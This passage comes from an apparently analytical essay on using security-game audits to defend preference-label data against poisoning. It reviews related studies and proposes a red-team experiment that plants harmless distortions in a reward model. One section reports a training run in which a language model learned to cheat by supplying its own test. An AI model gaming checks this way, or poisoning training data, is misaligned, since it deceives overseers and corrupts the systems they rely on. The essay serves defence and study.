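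Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, calculate an attacker's plans for misleading a defender over four and eight rounds. Each round, the defender fits a model of the attacker's behaviour to all past attacks and chooses the best policy for that model. The attacker can make up to 50 attacks per round and plans them all together, accepting losses now to distort what the defender learns later.

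The simulations covered 60 random games, with rewards of up to 10 and penalties down to −10. With 12 targets and four rounds, the attacker's average payoff per round was 1.03 when it knew that the defender was using a quantal response model. When the attacker assumed quantal response but the defender was using one of two other models, the average was 0.41 for one model and 0.20 for the other. Without manipulation, it was 0.03. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. In the game without manipulation, the defender played the Stackelberg equilibrium instead of learning, so some of the difference may come from using a behavioural model at all.

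The gain per round was smaller over eight rounds than over four, since manipulation near the end has little time to benefit the attacker. In one setting, the attacker did worse by assuming a complex model when the defender was using a simple one. Nguyen and Sinha offer no defence, but *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* offers one that works if the attacker values future gains less than present ones. The defender can wait before acting on what it observes, so that misleading it brings the attacker an immediate loss and only a distant reward. Delay may work against annotators who expect to leave soon, but hardly against an organized group that is able to wait.

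### What changes with preference data

None of these papers studies false preference labels, so applying their results to an audit is an inference. Blum and colleagues consider learning from past attacks questionable against terrorists but reasonable for routine problems such as smuggling. Annotators who falsify labels week after week resemble smugglers because they give the auditor repeated attacks to learn from, but if someone plans to plant only one backdoor, the auditor may not observe an attack until after the damage.

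The most obvious obstacle is the small number of rounds. Six weekly batches give six observations of an attacker's choice, which is enough to roughly estimate one switching point between two targets but not to learn about 20 sources. The next contract may also bring different annotators.

The algorithms also require the location of each attack, but auditors see only the attacks they catch. Suppose attackers hit P and V 60 times each, and the defender audits P one sixth of the time and V five sixths. If audits never miss, the defender finds about ten attacks at P and 50 at V, and may conclude that attackers prefer V. Dividing each count by the target's effective coverage recovers the true figure of 60, but the defender must know the detection rates, and the correction fails for targets with no coverage. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues depends on the defender noticing attacks on targets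 it barely protects, which a buyer of preference labels is likely to miss.

Honest disagreement adds false observations. If the defender misreads one response in ten, a seven-step binary search has only a 48% chance of containing no error, and one error can misdirect the rest of the search. Repeating each step three times and taking the majority raises the chance to 82% but requires 21 rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites proofs that a leader may be unable to get close to its Stackelberg payoff when the other player is strategic or noisy. A poisoner hiding among honest dissenters could be both strategic and noisy.

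The methods above assume one attacker per round, but several may be active in the same batch. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) allows several attackers to strike several targets at once, and the defender learns from the total number of attacks on each target. It still assumes that the defender sees these totals and that the damage from separate attacks adds up, which is often untrue of poisoned labels.

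The maximin guarantee holds despite all these problems because it depends only on the defender's own estimates, not on anything the attacker does. Balcan and colleagues' first regret bound holds even if someone chooses the sequence of attacker types after watching the defender. But if attackers imitate other types, the bound compares the defender's performance with that of the best policy against the imitated types. Gan and colleagues' rule keeps its guarantee only if the list of types is correct and the attacker keeps behaving like the type it pretends to be.

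It therefore seems unwise to move the policy far from maximin because of a few observed attacks. Past audits are more useful for estimating things the attacker has less control over, such as how often reviewers find planted false labels or reject honest ones. Before adopting any rule for adjusting the policy after attacks, the defender should test what each attacker type could gain by imitating another.

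To learn anything reliable later, the defender should record for every batch:

- the audit probabilities in force, when they changed, and what contributors had been told
- every target drawn for audit, including those where the reviewer found nothing
- the estimated detection and false-alarm rates at the time
- each reviewer's judgement and confidence, kept separate from the final decision about the label
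- how each false label came to light, whether through a random audit, a tip or the behaviour of the trained model
- the original labels, so that a better check can go back over them

It would also help to reserve a fixed share of audits, perhaps a tenth, for targets drawn with equal probability. Those audits would keep producing evidence about sources that the current policy treats as safe.

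## Testing the model's predictions

Game theorists have proved a lot about security games, but the proofs can't tell a buyer of preference labels whether real attackers behave as the model assumes. If the model fits reward-model training, an experiment should find that:

1. At equal cost, randomized audits leave less damage than a fixed rule once attackers have had time to adapt.
2. When the defender audits a source more often, attackers move to sources with fewer audits.
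3. Auditing where false labels could do the most damage works better than auditing where the data look odd.
4. The defender can leave some low-value sources unaudited without attracting attacks there.
5. A policy designed for an attacker who sees the audit probabilities costs the defender little if the attacker sees nothing.

A search of recent preprints found no experiment running such a game on preference data since Kim and colleagues proposed it in February 2026. The nearest match is *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), in which two language models play a Stackelberg game. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads that answer and writes another. The follower tries to make a group of preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader tries to prevent this. After training, the two models produced more comparisons on which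 the preference models disagreed strongly with each other and also contradicted a simulated judge's verdict. People could then label those comparisons.

Nobody in this game supplies false labels, and there is no audit budget. The follower also sees the leader's actual answer, not just the probabilities, so randomizing doesn't protect the leader the way it protects an auditor. The evidence on the five predictions must therefore come from other settings.

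### Fixed and moving checkpoints

The best evidence on randomization comes from a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), police chiefs named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned stations to hold every checkpoint on the best road, rotate checkpoints among the three roads on random days, or run no campaign. Stations in the first two groups held one to three checkpoints a week. The main phase covered 183 stations, after a pilot with 40.

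Accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25% where checkpoints rotated. Fixed checkpoints made no significant difference to either. The number of drunk drivers caught per night stayed steady at rotating checkpoints but fell at fixed ones, which is consistent with drivers learning which road to avoid.

This supports randomization against people who adapt, but the police rotated evenly among the roads, while a security game would weight them. Randomization was also compared with a checkpoint that never moves, which is a weaker alternative than a filter that examines every label. The result also depends on what drivers believed at the start. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of drivers' learning to the data and used it to simulate other campaigns. If drivers had correctly understood the police strategy from the beginning, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with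 90% of checkpoints on the preferred road, which is closer to a fixed rule than to choosing roads with equal probability.

In the fitted model, more checking made drivers avoid some roads and seek out others, so offences moved in a complex way. Earlier police research is mixed on whether crime moves. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Bogotá with suggestive evidence that extra patrols displaced property crime but little violent crime. They also cite studies in which crime fell near the heavily policed areas as well. In Chile, fish vendors responded to inspections by learning to disguise illegal sales.

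An attacker facing more audits of preference data seems at least as likely to disguise the attack as to move to another source. The attacker could stay with the same source and choose false labels that reviewers are less likely to recognize. The basic game only lets the attacker move between targets, so the defender would have to add disguised attacks as separate plans with lower detection rates.

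### Sources left unaudited

The two-batch example shows why a defender might ignore a source. With one reviewer auditing A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from either. If a successful attack on a third batch, C, is worth 0.5, the attacker prefers A or B even though nobody ever audits C, so auditing C would be wasted. An attack on C would therefore be evidence that the defender had misjudged the attacker's payoffs or that the attacker doesn't choose the best target. If C were worth 0.8, the defender would have to audit it some of the time.

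The support for this prediction is mostly theoretical. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes an analysis by the risk researcher Vicki Bier. She found that a defender sometimes has to leave targets uncovered to avoid driving attackers towards more valuable ones. At the time, nobody had tested her model in the real world.

The Rajasthan estimates offer little support for the model's predictions. In the trial's registration, Banerjee (2017) reports an earlier estimate that half of all checks should take place on roads with less crime. Even the later simulation with well-informed drivers puts a tenth of the checkpoints away from the preferred road. Given what drivers actually believed at the start, the best campaign was long and convinced them that the police were checking every road. The basic game leaves out this reason for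 auditing unimportant sources.

### Audits of a model that cheats

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested where to spend a limited audit budget during training. The adversary was the language model being trained rather than a person. The model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed a simple test, and it had learned to cheat by supplying its own version of the test. A stronger check exposed the cheating, but the budget allowed it on only a third of the programs that passed.

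The training method was GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same problem. With 16 answers per problem, a cheating answer is reinforced 15 times as strongly if it is the only one to pass as it is if 15 pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups of answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. An answer caught cheating received a reward as far below that of an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass was above it.

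They compared this rule with random audits that had the same penalty and percentage budget. Each run lasted 40 training steps and began with a 4-billion-parameter model that cheated in about 24% of its answers. Each of the three audit methods had three runs.

| Audit method | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
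| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| No audits | 53% |

The targeted audits also used about half as many strong checks, because fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped. On arithmetic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, the final cheating rate was 0.08% with targeted audits and 50% with random ones, though the random-audit result comes from a single run.

The success of targeted audits depended on both the budget and the penalty. When the budget covered 10% of passing answers, targeted audits failed, and cheating ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. When it covered 20%, cheating ended below 0.3%. In a separate comparison, where a caught cheat received only the ordinary reward for failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes did no better than auditing eight random groups, with 46% cheating against 42%. An auditor of preference labels faces a similar choice between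 deleting a flipped label, which removes its effect on the reward model, and correcting it, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. The experiment suggests that correction may be worth the extra work, but it didn't involve preference labels.

These results favour auditing where cheating most affects training over auditing at random. They don't show that this beats auditing unusual-looking answers, because no run tested that method. Part of the advantage came from a higher hit rate, since the groups with few passes also contained more cheating. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

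Earlier results on preference data are mixed. Min and colleagues found far more wrong labels when they selected pairs by influence score than when they sampled at random. But against a targeted attack, Trim-K, which selects pairs only by how much harm a flip could do, did worse than using no defence.

The winning rule in the cheating experiment was also almost entirely predictable, yet it beat random audits. This doesn't refute the case for randomization, because the model couldn't read the rule and plan around it. A person who knew the rule could respond by cheating where many other answers pass. When the penalty was mild, the share of cheats in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed did rise, from about half to over 80%. But this is weak evidence of evasion, because more cheating automatically means more passes per group.

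Li and colleagues tested only small models over short periods and treated the strong check as reliable. A second opinion on a preference label is much less reliable than running a program's real tests.

### Attackers who see nothing

If a policy is designed for an attacker who observes the audits, its loss against an attacker who knows nothing about them depends on how that attacker chooses a batch. In the two-batch game, if the ignorant attacker goes for the more valuable batch, A, the defender does best by always auditing A and loses nothing, while the game's policy loses 0.25. If the attacker tosses a coin, both policies lose 0.5. But against an attacker who sees the policy, always auditing A loses 1. By using the game's policy, the defender therefore risks an extra loss of 0.25 to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.75 if the attacker is observant.

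The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues supports the prediction only for attackers who play an equilibrium strategy, and the result can fail when they strike several targets. Taylor and colleagues report laboratory games in which people saw anything from none to all of the defender's policy. ARMOR's schedules earned more than uniform random protection in every condition, often by a large margin. But that comparison doesn't show how much more a policy designed for uninformed players would have earned. In Pita and colleagues' treasure games, the standard Stackelberg policy sometimes did worse than simple baselines.

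### What happened at the airport and in the port

Before ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport police ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, kept it in the same place all day, and changed its location from day to day in a fixed sequence that an observer could learn. Afterwards, they moved checkpoints during the day. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) mention that police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 in which police found firearms.

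The arrests are weak evidence for the game because a larger security budget let the police run several checkpoints at once, which would probably have found more guns under any schedule. Taylor and colleagues also calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six scheduled evenly at random. However, this calculation assumed that the game's payoffs were correct and that attackers respond optimally, so it can't test either assumption.

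In Boston, the U.S. Coast Guard found that PROTECT removed patterns from the patrol schedule and sent more patrols to high-value infrastructure. A Coast Guard team that plays terrorists judged deterrence to be more effective after the change. Crews reported more illicit activity without extra resources, but they had also received better instructions on how to patrol, so the new schedule may not be the only cause of the increase.

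None of these evaluations measured whether the number of attacks fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence would require counting attacks that never happened. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no data on how well airport dog patrols deterred attackers. TSA later studied how adversaries shift between targets. A test on preference data could measure deterrence better, since experimenters can pay people to attack and record every choice.

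### How the savings were calculated

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, estimated large net benefits from randomized airport patrols and from the scheduling of US air marshals on international flights. By assuming rational behaviour, they could value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure the airport or the flights were initially. They acknowledged large uncertainties about how much the risk fell.

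*Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) presents a calculation for ARMOR by a team that included both researchers.

| Benefit of ARMOR | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Two patrol teams instead of four, with 25% overtime | $3,031,891 |
| More drug seizures | $130,000 |
| More weapon seizures | $15,000 |
| Total | $3,176,891 |

Over ten years this comes to $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after subtracting the cost of about $1.1 million. When the team allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median net benefit was $29.0 million.

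Saved wages make up about 95% of the benefit, and the calculation leaves out the value of deterrence. Halved staffing is also hard to reconcile with the account of Taylor and colleagues, in which the police ran more checkpoints on a larger budget. Perhaps the airport would have needed four teams to get the same protection without ARMOR, but then the wage saving is hypothetical. Without that saving, the ten-year benefit falls to $1.45 million. The drug figure also looks wrong, since Maya describes it as 15 extra seizures at $1,000 each, which would be $15,000. With that correction and no wage saving, ARMOR would have cost more than it returned.

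von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give median net benefits of $530 million for IRIS, $36 million for PROTECT and $29 million for ARMOR. They class PROTECT's benefit as reduced vulnerability, so it isn't money that the Coast Guard saved. The evaluators worked at the same University of Southern California centre that had produced ARMOR and PROTECT, which is another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. On these estimates, a total that large depends on IRIS.

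### A test on disposable data

To test the predictions directly, experimenters could pay red teams, people who play the attacker, to distort a small reward model. The distortions should be harmless, such as a preference for answers that mention lighthouses. Each planted label would carry a mark visible only to the experimenters, who would delete the data and models afterwards. The rest of the dataset should contain real people's labels from several sources, because honest disagreement makes the audit difficult.

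The red teams would earn more the further the trained model adopted their distortion, and would lose part of their fee if an audit caught them. The experimenters would set these payments, offering more for success through some sources than others, so they would know every attacker's payoffs, which a real buyer never does. They should therefore test two versions of the game's policy, one calculated from the true payoffs and one from outside experts' estimates. If only the second fails, the problem is probably in the estimates rather than in the model of how attackers choose.

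Some teams would know the full policy, including the audit probabilities or the filter's threshold, but not the result of any random draw. Others would learn only whether the defender had accepted their own batches, and the rest would know nothing about the policy. Six rounds would give the teams time to adapt and would match the length of Lambert's example contract.

| Defence | What it does in each round |
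|---|---|
| Even random audits | Reviewers read labels drawn evenly from all sources |
| Outlier filter | Reviewers read the most unusual labels |
| Influence ranking | Reviewers read the labels with the most harmful estimated influence |
| Trim-K | Removes the pairs whose labels could matter most, without review |
| The game's policy | Draws sources with the calculated probabilities, and reviewers read random labels from them |

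Giving the defences equal budgets requires a common measure, because Trim-K uses no reviewers but can discard many honest labels. The experimenters could count reviewers' time, computing, and the cost of replacing honest labels towards every defence's budget.

There are six defences, counting both versions of the game's policy, and three levels of knowledge, which makes 18 combinations. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation in damage requires about 16 teams per combination, or 288 teams and 1,728 small training runs in total. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many teams. Language models could play some of the attackers cheaply, but people should play the rest, because the treasure games showed that people often don't choose the target with the best payoff.

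The main outcome should be how strongly the trained model shows the distortion in the last three rounds. The experimenters should also record how many planted labels survive, how many honest labels are lost, which sources each team attacks, and how much each team earns. Between rounds, they should raise the audit probability of a randomly chosen source to see whether informed teams stop attacking it. Before the first round, they should publish which results would count against each prediction.

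| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Randomized audits beat fixed rules | Informed teams do no more damage under the outlier filter or influence ranking than under the game's policy |
| Attacks move to less audited sources | Informed teams attack a source just as often after its audit probability rises |
| Potential damage is a better guide than oddness | The outlier filter leaves no more damage than influence ranking |
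| Some sources need no audits | Informed teams regularly attack the sources that the policy leaves unaudited |
| Planning for an observant attacker costs little | Against uninformed teams, the game's policy leaves over 10% more damage than the best other defence |

An experiment that finds "no more damage" counts only if it was large enough to detect a difference that would matter to a buyer. The 10% limit is a judgement, and a buyer with little money for audits might choose a lower limit.

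The worst result for the model would be if the game's policy, calculated from the true payoffs, did no better than uniformly random audits against teams that know the policy. Those conditions favour the game more than any real audit would, and uniformly random audits are simpler because they don't require a defender to estimate payoffs. If the policy does better than random audits with the true payoffs but worse with experts' estimates, the theory may be right about attackers, but a buyer would still do better with random audits.
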